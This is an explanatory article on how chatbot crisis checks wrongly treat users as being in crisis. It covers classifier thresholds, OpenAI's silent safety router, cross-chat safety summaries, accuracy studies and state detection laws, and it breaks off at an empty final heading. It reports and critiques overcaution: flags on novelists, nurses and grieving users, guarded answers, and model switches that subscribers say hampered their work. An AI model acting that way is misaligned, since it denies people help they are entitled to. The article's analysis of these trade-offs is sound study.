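# Contesting a chatbot's wrong judgement that a user is in crisis

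## How a chatbot comes to treat a user as being in crisis

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run automated checks for signs that a user may be suicidal or harming themselves. ChatGPT also checks for signs of psychosis or mania. When a check comes out positive, a helpline number may appear, the reply may become more guarded, or a different model may write it. A crisis flag is a system's output that marks a message, conversation or account as showing such signs, and a crisis classifier is a model that reads conversations and produces these flags. People who are not in crisis can also set off the checks. Companies publish figures for all users together, so individuals can't tell from them whether the system flagged them or whether it was right to.

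A novelist who is not in crisis might paste a draft chapter into a chatbot and ask for help with the pacing. The main character dies by suicide at the end of the chapter. A helpline message appears, and the chatbot's replies become more careful. It asks how the writer is feeling and tends to avoid discussing the scene. The reason depends on the chatbot, and the helpline message and the change of tone may well have separate causes.

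### From message to changed reply

The process is roughly the same at every company. A model checks the user's message, usually along with the messages before it, for signs of crisis. If the model flags the message, the chatbot responds differently. The companies differ mainly in which model they use for the check.

Claude is the simpler case. In a December 2025 post on user wellbeing, Anthropic described its suicide and self-harm classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations for moments when further resources could help. When the classifier flags a conversation, a banner appears with contacts from ThroughLine, which maintains a worldwide directory of helplines. Anthropic's help page *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says the banner comes from a separate detection system, not directly from Claude. Claude's tone depends on its training and on the standing instructions it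 receives before every conversation, both of which cover how to handle distress. The novelist could therefore see a banner during a normal discussion of pacing, or find Claude solicitous when no banner has appeared.

Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm risk lists what its classifier should detect, including fiction with significant themes of suicide and requests for advice on helping someone else in distress. The classifier therefore worked as specified when it showed the novelist a banner. But the novelist is not in crisis, and a banner that Anthropic counts as a correct detection can look like a mistake to them.

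*Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) describes several layers of safeguards in ChatGPT, beginning with the chat model itself. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language. It also trains them to direct anyone who expresses suicidal intent to professional help (the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in Britain, and an online directory elsewhere). Classifiers also check the model's replies and block those that go against its safety training, with stricter settings for minors and logged-out users. Because these classifiers assess ChatGPT's replies, a blocked reply need not mean that any system classified the user as being in danger.

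A helpline number in ChatGPT therefore does not prove that a separate crisis classifier was involved. The chat model may have read the chapter and included the number in its answer, using the same process that would otherwise have produced notes on pacing. "Flag" is then a loose word, because there may be no stored label. This makes the judgement awkward to contest, since the novelist can point to the transcript but perhaps not to any recorded decision.

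Where a classifier does the work, it typically gives a score, and the company sets a threshold above which the system acts. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that some content had slipped past its blocks, usually because a classifier had underestimated how severe it was, and said that it was tuning the thresholds. A company that moves a threshold trades one kind of error for another, and four terms describe the trade:

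- A false positive is a crisis flag on a user who is not in crisis, such as the novelist.
- A false negative is a user in crisis whom the system does not flag.
- Sensitivity, which engineers usually call recall, is the share of real cases that the classifier flags.
- Specificity is the share of people not in crisis whom the classifier rightly leaves unflagged.

Lowering a classifier's threshold raises its sensitivity and reduces its specificity. More people in danger see the helpline, but so do more people who are not in danger, such as novelists writing about a crisis. Improving both measures at once requires a better classifier or more context.

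OpenAI and Anthropic are both fairly open about preferring false positives to missed cases. In a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. The footnote is about the system OpenAI uses to estimate how common such conversations are, but the same trade-off applies to a classifier that acts on live conversations. Anthropic tells users that it would "rather offer support when it's not needed" than miss someone who could use it. That preference is easy to defend when a wrongly flagged user only has to dismiss a banner, but it needs more justification when the flag also changes which model answers or what the model will discuss.

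### Four levels at which a flag can sit

How long a mistaken flag affects the user depends on whether it is attached to a single message, a whole conversation, a note that the system carries from one conversation to the next, or the account.

A flag that applies to a single message lasts the shortest time. ChatGPT's safety router, which switches from the user's chosen model to another when a message is judged sensitive, worked this way when OpenAI introduced it. If the novelist's next question was about commas, the chosen model could answer it.

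Gemini is an example of a chatbot that flags a whole conversation. Google's *An update on our mental health work*, from April 2026, describes two levels of response: a "Help is available" module when a conversation suggests that the user may need mental health information, and a one-touch link to a crisis hotline when it indicates a potential crisis over suicide or self-harm. CTV News reported that the hotline option, once activated, stays visible for the rest of the conversation. One misread message can therefore affect the rest of the chat. Claude's banner, after it has appeared, does not come up again for about two hours. This timer controls the display, and Anthropic does not say on its help page whether the classifier's verdict on the conversation lasts longer.

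Earlier messages can also lead a chatbot to treat a user as being in crisis without any visible flag. A language model processes them together with the newest message, so the suicide scene can keep influencing replies long after the novelist has moved to another chapter. OpenAI has worked to strengthen this effect for real warning signs. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model that became ChatGPT's default that spring, reports improvements in ChatGPT's ability to recognise subtle signs across long, high-stakes conversations.

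In 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are notes that carry over from one conversation to another. An error in one of these notes can make the chatbot's answers cautious in a later chat on a different subject, where the user has no reason to connect that caution with something written days before.

The best documented consequences for a user's account concern danger to other people. When OpenAI detects a user who is planning to harm others, a small team reviews the conversations and can ban the account, and OpenAI may refer an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI said in an August 2025 post that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for privacy. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the nearest equivalent for an adult at risk of suicide, an optional feature that can alert a person the user has named after a serious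 flag and human review. Neither post mentions a standing "at risk" label on an adult's account. Anthropic promises users "no consequences for your account" from their decision to use the helplines, but that promise does not cover the flag itself.

### The safety router

The best-known dispute over ChatGPT's judgements about its users began with the router in GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025. For each query, the router chose between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which the system detected "signs of acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI explained that reasoning models had followed safety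 guidelines more consistently in its tests and had better resisted attempts to manipulate them. It did not say how users would find out about a switch.

The technical data behind a ChatGPT reply name the model that wrote it, and on 27 September a user reported on X that some replies were coming from "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model that OpenAI had not documented. A day later, a user writing as Lex (2025) published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, which examined 48 exchanges. The data showed that an automatic switcher was active and that the safety model had answered prompts Lex meant for GPT-5's automatic mode. Many of the prompts had nothing to do with distress. The most telling evidence is a pair of requests for a summary. "Distil that last reply for me" went to the ordinary model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety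 model. The second request adds a compliment and the name the user had given the chatbot.

Lex has the few clear cases needed to establish that the router sometimes rerouted harmless, affectionate messages, but calling the evidence irrefutable, as Lex does, is too strong. All 48 exchanges come from one user's conversations with a chatbot persona, Lex's account of the classifier's reasoning is guesswork, and a single pair of prompts cannot separate the effect of the compliment from the effects of the name or the earlier conversation. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that other users had obtained similar results. It also reported signs of another undocumented model, which seemed to handle prompts that might be asking for something illegal.

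Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system. When conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system might switch mid-chat to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 designed for such contexts. Turley wrote that the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

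Turley presented this as the system that OpenAI had already announced, but his description was broader. It covered sensitive and emotional topics rather than just acute distress, and messages could now also go to a model other than the reasoning models. Under the wording of 2 September, a rerouted user could conclude that the system had probably detected signs of a crisis, but under Turley's wording the message might simply have been emotional. A novelist who discovered that another model had answered would therefore have only weak evidence of a crisis flag.

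The switching angered paying subscribers, who could not turn it off or easily tell when it happened, as Nield reported for TechRadar in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. One subscriber wrote of "silent overrides". Customer support told another, who posted *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* on OpenAI's community forum, that the cause was a "safety routing" test. This subscriber was paying for access to GPT-4o, an older model, but could not lock a chat to it, and said the replacement was more limited and filtered, which harmed ongoing projects. These complaints come from people who noticed the switch and disliked it, so there is no way to tell from them how many switches went unnoticed, or how many led to a better answer for someone who really was in trouble. Turley's remedy of asking the chatbot also works only if the user already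 suspects a switch and asks while the other model is still answering.

OpenAI changed the arrangement within a week. On 3 October, it announced in its *Model Release Notes* that GPT-5 Instant, the fast chat model, now did as well as the reasoning model on sensitive conversations. OpenAI would therefore send sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant whenever the user had chosen the automatic mode or a model without reasoning. It said the aim was to give helpful answers faster.

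In December OpenAI removed the router for most users. It stopped automatic switching to reasoning models on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, and made GPT-5.2 Instant the default for both. In its release note of 11 December, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, OpenAI presented the change as one about reasoning and maximising choice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reported that ChatGPT also stopped forwarding these users' messages when they showed psychological distress, that OpenAI justified this by GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety tests, and that the router stayed in place for the Plus and Pro plans. The loss was probably smaller than it sounds, because sensitive messages had gone to an Instant model since October and free users now had an Instant model for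 everything. On 13 February 2026 OpenAI also retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the forum subscriber who wanted to keep that model can no longer use it there.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses a safety router in late 2026. Its release notes through the end of May contain no further entry on sensitive messages. *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from the middle of the year, explains how to turn off automatic switching between the Instant and Thinking models but does not mention safety routing. Its successor, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, covers switches when a user reaches a usage limit and extra checks on some biological and cybersecurity requests. OpenAI may have dropped the router for emotional messages, or it may run one without describing it on these pages.

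The shift of this work into the chat model itself is better documented. OpenAI tests GPT-5.5 Instant without the surrounding safeguards to make sure the model behaves well enough on its own. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported safer responses in severe cases where the danger emerges from the broader context rather than an explicit request, and fewer unnecessary refusals of harmless requests. If that holds in everyday use, the novelist should run into fewer false alarms. The remaining ones will be harder to spot because a cautious reply from the default model carries the same model name as any other reply, whereas a router left another model's name in the data.

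### Safety summaries

Until 2026, a user who disliked how a conversation had turned could usually get a clean start by opening a new one. Safety summaries make this less effective. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes them as short, factual notes about earlier context that bears on safety. Without them, ChatGPT would treat an ordinary-looking request as routine even if an earlier conversation contained hints that the person intended harm.

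A model that OpenAI has trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. They are part of its work on suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI says it may later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. ChatGPT is supposed to use a note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern in a later chat. ChatGPT may then try to calm the situation, withhold details or steer the user towards a safer alternative. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much earlier context could be relevant and how long ChatGPT should keep considering that context. OpenAI keeps the notes "only for a limited time" but does not say how long.

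Suppose a note records that the novelist discussed a suicide at length but omits that it was a character's. A few days later, the novelist asks about the safe dose of a parent's sleeping tablets. The chatbot gives a guarded answer and suggests talking to someone, and nothing in the new chat connects this response to the chapter. Outsiders cannot tell how often the system makes this kind of mistake. In OpenAI's own evaluation, the notes scored well for factuality but lower than for relevance, which suggests that at least some contained inaccuracies.

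The notes are separate from Memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT retain personal details and preferences. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains how users can view a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, correct it, delete it or turn the feature off. It adds that turning Memory off does not disable "limited safety and security uses of context" in rare, high-risk situations, and OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* repeats this. Temporary chats stay out of the user's history, but according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the system may still draw on earlier conversations in them for safety purposes. OpenAI does not say there whether a temporary chat can itself lead to a safety summary.

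OpenAI also does not say, in the May announcement or on these help pages, whether users can see a safety summary, whether ChatGPT tells them that one exists, or whether deleting the original conversation also deletes the summary. Users may still be able to reach the summaries, but OpenAI gives detailed instructions for reviewing and removing saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps, and none for safety summaries. The only documented end to a mistaken summary is therefore its expiry. If users had full access, a person who was planning harm could read the summary, delete it and carry on. That risk is a reason to restrict deletion, but a weaker reason to stop the novelist from learning that a summary exists and adding to it that the dead man was fictional.

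## What makes a crisis flag wrong

If the novelist could add to the safety summary that the dead man was a character, that would correct the record about the chapter, but it would not show that the novelist is safe. People arguing about crisis flags easily confuse whether the record is accurate with whether the person is safe, because one flag can mean several things and may be true in one sense and false in another.

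### What a flag can mean

A flag may amount to any of three claims:

- A text claim is that a message or conversation contains signs of risk.
- A state claim is that the person is at risk now.
- A forecast is that the person may come to harm.

Anyone with the transcript and the company's definition of a "sign" can check a claim about what the user wrote. Checking a claim about the user's state requires talking to them, ideally within hours. A forecast is very hard to test on one person. If a system gives someone a one-in-twenty chance of self-harm and they don't harm themselves, the estimate may still have been right, since it implies that nineteen in twenty such people won't.

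OpenAI uses more than one of these meanings in its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations. It counts conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", which is a claim about the text. It also describes its work as detecting when a user "may be experiencing thoughts of suicide", which is closer to a claim about the user's state. It defines precision by how many of the flagged conversations "really are unsafe", so a flag could count as correct even if the user was in no danger.

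*Aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of language models as graders of chatbot safety, makes the usual case for accepting such flags. It compares the crisis flag to a smoke alarm and argues that a false positive only means a human has to take a second look. That is reasonable in a clinic, where someone does take the second look. But if the flag automatically changes a chatbot's reply, the system treats a claim about the text as a claim about the user's state, and nobody has checked whether the second follows from the first.

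### Three kinds of error

The simplest error is misreading the text, such as mistaking a joke, a quotation or a story for a statement about the user. For *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) recorded what teenagers typed on their phones. In one group, trained staff sorted all 8,247 entries that a list of suicide-related terms had flagged, and found that only 53% concerned suicide. About a fifth of those were jokes or exaggeration, such as "missed the bus kms" (kms is short for "kill myself"). Others were lyrics, film references, video-game talk or worry about friends. An estimated 14.5% expressed the writer's own genuine, current and active suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

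Whether it is wrong to flag a worried question about a friend depends on what the flag is meant to detect. In *CRADLE Bench*, Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) had mental health professionals label Reddit posts for signs of crisis, counting only the poster's own experiences. Anthropic wants its classifier to detect requests for advice on helping someone else. Flagging the question would therefore be a false positive on the benchmark but a correct detection at Anthropic. The wider definition has some basis, because Bloom and colleagues found that teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour wrote more often about other people's suicidal thoughts and more often offered support. A question about a friend may therefore be weak evidence about the person asking, but it doesn't justify addressing that person as the one in crisis.

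A system can also read every word correctly and draw the wrong conclusion. Clinicians distinguish passive suicidal thoughts, such as a wish to be dead, from active ones, which involve intent, a method or preparation. One poster hoped to die in their sleep. The professionals who worked with Byun and colleagues labelled this passive, while GPT-5 labelled it active and Claude 4 Sonnet chose both labels. Someone who has lived with passive thoughts for years and has no intention of acting on them can dispute a chatbot's assumption that they are in danger tonight, even if they can hardly deny that their message expresses suicidal thoughts.

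The same gap exists for psychosis. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a study of how people and chatbots reinforce each other's false beliefs, counts a message as delusional if its writer seems to believe something physically or logically impossible, or "highly implausible relative to shared reality". A churchgoer who writes that a dead saint answers her prayers might fit that description, depending largely on whose reality counts as shared, but she need not be ill. *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (2026) warns that even in people known to have delusions, finding delusional content does not establish how clinically significant it is. That also depends on how the person feels about the belief and what they do because of it.

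The third error is to keep relying on a flag that was once right. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) followed users of Sona, a mental health chatbot. In the study's second phase, 133 people reported on a standard questionnaire that they had recently had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Of the 83 who answered again 30 days later, 45 reported no such thoughts. A flag still based on the first answer would have been out of date for more than half of those 83.

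Sona's designers tried to limit this problem. Its classifier can use records of earlier conversations as background, but it may raise an alert only if the current conversation contains supporting evidence. Discarding the old records altogether would lose useful information, because a past crisis can remain relevant to a forecast long after it has ended. About 16% of people treated in hospital for self-harm harm themselves again within a year of leaving, according to a figure that Spittal and colleagues used in a review of suicide prediction discussed below.

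### Four hard cases

The novelist's case looks like a plain misreading, but a rule that fiction never counts as a sign of crisis would be a mistake, because a user can present a real crisis as a story. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* describes a study in which Transluce, a nonprofit that works on AI oversight, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants. The models often went along with requests for stories or role-play about the user's own death, and treated a clearly personal request as an ordinary writing task. The novelist's best evidence is therefore details such as a named character, earlier chapters and a question about pacing, which prove much more than the label "fiction" does.

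A different problem arises when a nurse asks how many tablets of a common painkiller would kill an adult. Staff in the phone study coded "how many aspirin will kill you?" as a search for lethal means, and such entries were more common among teenagers with a suicidal history. The claim about the text is therefore correct if the definition covers questions about methods. The system goes wrong when it infers that the nurse is in danger, and it can't detect this mistake from the question alone, because a person in danger might type the same words. Knowing the nurse's job would help, though the system usually can't verify it.

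A bereaved parent might write, "I just want to be with her again." This could be a passive wish to die under the benchmark's definition, or it could be how people talk about missing someone. *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* notes that people bereaved by suicide often experience severe, lasting grief and have a raised risk of suicide themselves. If the daughter died by suicide, the flag may be reasonable as a forecast even though the parent is in no immediate danger. The parent may not object to the judgement, but may be hurt to get a helpline number when they wanted to talk about their daughter.

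The hardest case is a person who says strangers are following them and is right. The account may well be "highly implausible relative to shared reality", so a classifier that uses this definition can apply it perfectly and still flag someone who has no delusion. The missing evidence is outside the chat, in a police report or a neighbour's camera footage. Insisting doesn't help much, because it may only add more of the kind of text that raised the flag.

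OpenAI published a sample reply to a user who says that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The reply firmly rejects the claim about stolen thoughts, which is safe because stealing thoughts is impossible. It is more careful about the aircraft, and allows that what the user sees may still seem "unusual or unexplained". But it also includes the point that people can feel targeted when they are anxious, and that the feeling doesn't mean it is happening. That may be kind to the user in the example, but it would be bad advice for someone with a real stalker, and the chat alone isn't always enough to distinguish the two.

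### How accurately language models find signs of risk

Most studies of detection test text claims. Their results look excellent on tidy material and much less so on the things people really type.

The tidiest test comes from Verily, a health technology company. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) evaluated its crisis filter on messages written by language models. Half of these described a crisis of some kind, including psychosis. The harmless half was about topics such as appointments, insurance and diet, which few systems would mistake for a crisis. The researchers also ran the filter on messages from an outside dataset about suicide and self-harm, where crisis and harmless messages are harder to tell apart.

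*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations blind, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of a language model that the company used to audit its safeguards. The table compares these results with those of three other studies: the Sona study, which ran Claude Opus 4.7 on benchmark dialogues; the phone study, which used GPT-4o mini; and the study of delusions.

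| Study | Text | Reference standard | Real cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues, own data | 1,800 simulated messages | Two clinicians | 99% | 7 of 900 harmless messages |
| Nelson and colleagues, outside data | 794 messages | Two clinicians | 98% | 14% of harmless messages |
| Glasner and colleagues | 367 benchmark dialogues | Four clinical experts | 58 of 58 | 2 of 309 harmless dialogues |
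| Stamatis and colleagues | 600 real chatbot conversations | Clinicians | 6 of 6 | 5 of 594 harmless conversations, or 5 of 11 flags |
| Bloom and colleagues | 171,468 real phone entries | Trained staff | 86% | 64% of flags |
| *The Dynamics of Delusion* | Users' chat messages | Most common verdict of three raters | 80% | 33% of flags |

In the Ash result, nearly half the flags were wrong despite a specificity of 99.2%, because real cases were rare, at six in 600. With so few cases, the perfect detection rate is also uncertain, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 54%. In the phone study too, most of the model's flags were wrong even though specificity exceeded 98%.

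A filter's measured error rates can change with the test used. Nelson and colleagues also tried a general moderation model that OpenAI offers to developers. It raised one false alarm on Verily's own messages but missed 58% of the crises. On the outside dataset, it caught 88% of the crises and wrongly flagged about 10% of harmless messages. These figures do not measure how often ChatGPT's own checks misfire. The benchmark behind the Sona result excluded from its harmless group any dialogue with a signal strong enough to warrant an alert, so it left out many of the borderline cases that users are likely to contest.

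The threshold for a flag also affects the share of false alarms. Slingshot AI's auditing model judged each conversation four times. In September 2025, one positive verdict was enough to flag a conversation. Clinicians reviewed 276 conversations that the auditing model had flagged but the live classifier had not, and found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 231 of them (84%). In December, the company required three positive verdicts, and clinicians found neither in 33 of 68 conversations of this kind (49%).

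Inferring a writer's state from the text is harder still. Bloom and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to pick out entries that expressed the writer's own genuine, current suicidal thoughts or behaviour. It found 65% of them, and only 34% of its picks were right. The researchers did not train this small, old model for the task, and they gave it only what the teenagers typed, without the messages they were answering. A current model given the whole conversation would probably do better. On the benchmark of Reddit posts, which also covers abuse and harassment, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet matched the professionals' complete set of labels for about 82% of posts.

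The Sona study is unusual because clinicians contacted people after an alert and asked how they were. They completed 71 assessments in the second phase. In 30, the person answered "no" to every question about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. Another 40 had a positive result but no current suicidal thoughts, and one person was thinking about suicide at the time. These results don't give a false-positive rate for the classifier, because 50 of the assessments followed a questionnaire answer and only 21 followed an alert from a chat. Clinicians also couldn't reach more than half of the people who had triggered alerts, and some of those they reached may have played down their thoughts. Still, the results show that a person can show signs of risk without being in an emergency. One participant who appreciated the call said they had not been in crisis and were "just talking about my history".

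Asking a second model may not help a wrongly flagged user much, because models that share a bias will confirm each other's mistakes. In *aipsy-judge*, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 93% of 3,000 items when asked whether a crisis was present. The share each flagged still ranged from 10.7% to 16.2%, and compared with a psychologist they tended to flag too much.

Some prominent tests do not measure false alarms. In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reported for TIME on research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but less reliable at referring people to help. According to UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, the company Scale AI tested 25 models on 718 dialogues by clinicians and crisis counsellors, and in about 35% of them the models recognised distress but offered no resources. Every dialogue simulated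 a person in crisis, so a model would have lost no marks for treating everybody as suicidal.

### The record of suicide prediction in medicine

A company that treats a flag as a forecast is attempting something that medicine has tried for decades with little success. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms' specificity was high, at 91% to 95%, but their sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%. In the studies that followed patients over time, the algorithms rated more than half of those who later harmed themselves or died by suicide as low risk. Of the people they rated high risk, about 6% died by suicide in the studies of suicide, and 16% to 17% needed hospital treatment in the studies of self-harm. The researchers judged the algorithms too inaccurate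 for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and no better than the older questionnaires.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025). They identified 167 models. Researchers had tested only 14 of them on new data, but five of those performed well. They note that England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises against using such models to predict repeat self-harm, partly on the basis of a review of just two studies. They add that without a model, services that must ration care rely on a clinician's subjective judgement.

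The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Seyedsalehi and colleagues mainly assess whether a model ranks people correctly by risk and gives them realistic probabilities. A model can do both even if most people in its highest-risk group never come to harm. Such a ranking could help a hospital decide whom to call first, but it is much weaker grounds for telling one person that they are in danger. Most of this research used health records, whereas a chat may contain something more immediate, such as a plan for tonight. That is a reason to take an explicit statement seriously, but it doesn't show that a chatbot can forecast harm from vaguer signs.

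### Why there is often no ground truth

Calling a flag false requires a reliable record of what was true at the time. For claims about a person's state, that record often doesn't exist. *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* points out that suicidal thoughts fluctuate through the day and can lead to an attempt within minutes. Delusional thinking also comes and goes. A clinician who finds a person well on Thursday has therefore learned little about Tuesday night. Likewise, a later crisis doesn't prove that an earlier flag was right.

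Researchers often label their data using a substitute for the condition they want to detect. *AI Psychosis* (2026) trained a classifier of delusion-related language on 3,000 Reddit posts, labelling each post as delusional or not according to the forum it appeared in. The classifier caught 88% of the posts from the relevant forums, and 94% of the posts it flagged came from those forums. But when two people labelled 100 of the posts by hand, they agreed with the forum-based labels only 80% of the time. The 88% and 94% figures measure how well the classifier recognises posts from certain forums, not how well it recognises delusions, let alone illness.

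Experts can agree fairly well on claims about a text if they have detailed rules. By the third round of trial labelling for Byun and colleagues, the professionals agreed perfectly on current active suicidal thoughts and almost perfectly on current passive ones. Agreement on psychosis seems harder to reach. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, three raters agreed only moderately on which user messages endorsed a delusion, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

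Agreement declines further when experts judge what a situation calls for. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 researchers usually want as a minimum, and disagreement was worst on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their ratings. One approach put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and a third gave more weight to culture. OpenAI's own clinicians also disagreed in some cases. The three psychiatrists were rating replies, not diagnosing users, so their disagreement bears mainly on whether a cautious reply was right. The paper also cites trials of the American diagnostic manual in which agreement between clinicians on diagnoses ranged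 from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the disorder, and an analysis that found clinical judgement of suicide risk barely better than chance.

A user has the strongest case when the system has misread the text, because the transcript can show the mistake. A user who says "I wrote that, but I was never in danger" may be right, but there may be no way for either the user or the company to prove whether the danger was real.

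### The demand for "evidence-based methods"

Nearly a dozen US states now require operators of companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to help, according to Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum. Several of these states require "evidence-based methods" of detection, while Connecticut's law refers to "clinical best practices and expertise" in responding to such users. The laws often don't define key terms such as "suicidal ideation", and operators must guess which methods a regulator would accept.

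Hanson objects that no accurate, widely validated method of predicting a person's intent to harm themselves is known to work at scale outside clinical settings. This is a sound objection to forecasts, and the PLOS Medicine results suggest that prediction may not work well in clinical settings either. The objection is weaker against a duty to notice explicit statements, because language models do that well in the studies above and most of the laws, as Hanson describes them, concern what users express. Oregon's law also includes "intent", which requires the operator to infer the person's state of mind from the text.

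The laws could produce more wrong flags for indirect statements. Hanson describes a test in which researchers gave a chatbot the message, "I wonder about death lately, but not how or when it would happen." The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources, which Hanson regards as a missed cry for help. It might be one if it came from a real user, but a philosophy student or someone just home from a funeral could write the same sentence, and an operator that lowers its threshold to catch it will flag them too.

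The term "evidence-based" does not limit how many people an operator may wrongly flag. An operator could cite good evidence that its method finds people in danger and have none about how often it flags people who are not. Many of the laws also require operators to report referrals, but as totals that count false alarms and real cases together.

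## What aggregate figures can show about one user's case

Most of what the public knows about ChatGPT's crisis checks also comes from aggregate figures, which describe a whole population of users or test cases and give no information on any one person. OpenAI has published several on sensitive conversations since October 2025. None of them is a false-positive rate for flags, so the novelist can't learn from them how often flags are wrong.

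### What OpenAI's figures measure

The last row of this table comes from OpenAI's May 2026 post announcing safety summaries. The other rows come from its October 2025 post about its work on sensitive conversations.

| Figure | What it measures | What a flagged user still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% of weekly users | Users whose conversations include explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | How many of them were in danger |
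| 0.07% of weekly users | Users showing possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | How many of them were ill |
| 91% compliance | ChatGPT's behaviour in difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm | How ChatGPT treats people who are not in crisis |
| 92% compliance | ChatGPT's behaviour in difficult test conversations about mental health | The same |
| 71–77% agreement | How often clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable | Whether they would agree that a user was in crisis |
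| 4.34 out of 5 | Average factuality score of safety summaries | How many summaries contained a serious error |

The two percentages of users come closest to what a flagged person would want to know. OpenAI calls them an "initial analysis" and warns that they may change materially as its definitions and methods develop. It also reports that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The user rate for suicidal signs uses a narrower definition, covering only explicit signs of planning or intent, so dividing one rate by the other wouldn't show how many messages put a typical user in the count.

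News outlets often turn the user rate into a head count. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied it to 900 million weekly users to get more than 1.35 million people expressing suicidal plans or intent every week. The multiplication is right, but the rate dates from when ChatGPT had about 800 million users. The rate also covers people whose conversations contained certain signs, so the 1.35 million includes the novelist if the system mistook the novelist's chapter for a plan.

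The 91% and 92% are scores for ChatGPT's replies. Each test used more than 1,000 difficult conversations and was graded automatically. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which gives similar scores, explains that a language model checks each reply for content that OpenAI's policies disallow. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, so the failure rate is much higher than in ordinary use. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* mistakenly applied the test failure rate to ordinary use, reporting that ChatGPT fails to direct people to helplines 9% of the time. The scores are even less useful to the novelist, because these tests, like Scale AI's, presumably don't penalise an unnecessary helpline number.

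The clinicians were also judging replies, and chance could account for much of their 71–77% agreement. Two clinicians who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time, and two who each approved 80% at random would agree 68% of the time. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair".

The average score for safety summaries doesn't show how good any one user's summary was. Suppose the scores run from 1 to 5. An average of 4.34 could mean that about two-thirds of the summaries scored 4 and the rest 5, so that none had more than a small slip. It could also mean that five in six were perfect and one in six was badly wrong. OpenAI doesn't publish the distribution. The score also covers only the quality of the summaries the system wrote, not whether it should have written them.

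OpenAI tested whether summaries made ordinary chats worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. That is reassuring for most people. But if one user in a thousand got worse answers because of a misleading summary, an average over ordinary chats would hardly change.

### Newer figures from 2026

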